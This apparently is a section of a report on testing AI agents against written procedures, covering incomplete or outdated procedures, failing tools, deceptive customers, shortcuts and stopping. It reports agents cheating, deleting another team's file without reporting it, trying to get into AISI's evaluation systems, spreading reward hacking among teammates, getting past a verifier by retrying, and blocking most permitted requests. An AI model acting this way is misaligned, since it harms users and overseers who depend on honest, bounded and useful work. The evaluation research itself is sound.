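The bound also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

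### Procedures with gaps, conflicts and outdated steps

Most guided tests use a procedure that its writers believe is complete. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) explains why real procedures seldom are. A company rule might require a manager's approval for expenses above $250 but leave out whether staff apply it to exactly $250, where to find the manager's ID, and how to submit the request. Experienced staff know these things, and nobody writes them down. The paper concludes that an agent "inevitably fails" with such a document unless a person helps refine it. That is too strong, because an agent could look up the missing details or ask for them. But a guided test with a complete procedure doesn't show whether it would.

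A procedure can also become wrong after testing. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 software releases and found that each one made part of the written skills for that software obsolete, typically 92 lines. The researchers selected these releases, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary update does this. Nothing warns an agent that a line is obsolete, so the agent can still follow it. Codex CLI, for example, rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file.

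The researchers then gave six frontier agents the old skills and the full list of code changes, and asked them to update the skills. The agents scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that balances finding the obsolete lines against leaving the valid ones alone. The measure counts harmless rewordings as errors, so the scores somewhat understate the quality of the updates. On the other hand, these agents knew that something had changed, which an agent in the middle of a job would have to realise for itself.

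Two sound procedures can conflict as well. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power. Its reasoning was that the procedure for an electrical fire had required the battery to be off. In other cases from the benchmark, a model left out a step that it carried out in another run of the same scenario. Inability to perform the step can't explain those failures, and an evaluator who ran each scenario once could miss them.

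To test for such problems, an evaluator can delete a fact the agent needs or make two steps contradict each other, and decide in advance which responses count as correct. The faulty warehouse tool was an accidental test of this kind.

### Failing tools and difficult customers

Tools can change even when the procedure stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by running the tasks again with a disturbance, dividing the new success rate by the old one and capping the result at 1. In one version, tools time out or return errors. In another, the tools still work, but the harness renames a parameter, reorders the fields or changes the date format. An agent whose success rate drops from 70% to 49% has a robustness of 0.7.

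By the same ratio, GPT-4o's robustness to failing tools in the earlier customer-service experiment was 0.59 when its prompt contained the whole procedure and 0.98 when it received one step at a time. A test with working tools would not have shown this difference.

Customers can also pressure the agent with false claims to get a change that the policy forbids. Kang and colleagues tested this on 20 airline tasks. The customer succeeded in 20.0% of runs against the agent alone and in 8.7% against the agent with PolicyGuide, whose verifier accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool confirms them. With four runs per task, the difference is about nine runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

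*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) pairs runs where the simulated user is cooperative with runs where the user is difficult. One kind of difficult user never lies but doesn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions. For example, a customer at the refund desk who has bought two lamps might ask to return "the lamp". If the agent picks the more recent order without asking, the customer lets it go ahead. The study attributes a failure to the agent only if the agent could have avoided the mistake, as it could here by listing both orders.

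### Agents that can comply but take a shortcut

If the prescribed route is also the easiest one, a guided test measures whether an agent can comply, but not whether an agent that can comply tends to do so when an easier way is available.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

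| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain, because the scenarios come from only 11 environments. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a margin of 1.2% to 7.8%.

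The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where each task has explicit rules and limits. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it analysed sometimes tried to break these rules. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Explaining the rule again might not have helped in those runs, because the model had already thought of it.

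An agent's disposition also depends on its setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A firm that tests its agent alone and then uses it in a team may therefore see behaviour very different from what it saw in testing.

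An evaluator can separate ability from disposition by running the same tasks with and without a shortcut. The shop could add a tool that marks a customer as verified without asking any questions, and state in the procedure that only supervisors may use it. If the agent properly verifies 97 of 100 customers without the tool but only 80 with it available, most of the new failures are due to disposition. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) uses a similar method for command-line tasks, planting shortcuts that a program can detect. Efroni also varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcuts, to test whether a warning deters agents from using ones it doesn't mention.

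Safeguards designed to catch mistakes may not stop an agent that persists. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised database change after each customer message, but then lets the agent try again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 recorded situations, the change went through every time. They scripted the retries, so the test does not measure how often agents would exploit this gap on their own.

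### When an agent should leave the procedure

For an auditor, any departure from the procedure is a problem. *One Step at a Time* argues for a fixed path because the firm knows in advance what the agent will do, each step leaves a record that a program can read, and a failure can be traced to one step. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying the sequence of actions makes compliance harder to audit, even if every run succeeds.

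One argument for flexibility is that procedures are sometimes wrong. *Demystifying Agent Skills* lists following a skill too rigidly and using one in the wrong context among the main ways skills fail. *One Step at a Time* also acknowledges that an agent with a fixed path can no longer correct itself against the full procedure.

These views conflict less if the agent can stop and object. An agent that cannot find a way to verify a customer can report this and wait. The auditor then has a clear record, and the agent does not have to carry out a faulty step. Inventing another check would be much harder to defend. AISI describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. Instead of reporting the problem, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

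An agent can also stop too readily. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) used SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark (unrelated to SOP-Bench) in which the procedure permits some requests and forbids others. With the procedure in its prompt, the model blocked 94% of the forbidden requests but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. When a second model judged each call, 98% of the forbidden requests were blocked but only 24% of the permitted ones were completed. With formal rules enforcing the procedure, the model still completed 90% of the permitted requests, so strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent this cautious.

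A single guided score would hide this trade-off because it depends on the mix of requests. The model with the procedure in its prompt would score 79% if half of the requests were forbidden, but 67% if only a tenth were. The 64% score on permitted requests matters more to a shop whose customers mostly ask for refunds they are entitled to.

An agent can also transfer a customer to a person unnecessarily, or fail to make a transfer that is needed. PolicyGuide's 160 telecom runs included 18 failures. In ten, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent wrote that a transfer was necessary but never made one.

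A fair test of stopping therefore needs pairs of tasks. In one task, the shop's identity-check tool is broken, and the agent should report this without paying the refund. In the other, the tool works but takes several attempts, and the agent should keep trying and complete the refund. An agent that always stops or always pays will pass only one task in each pair.
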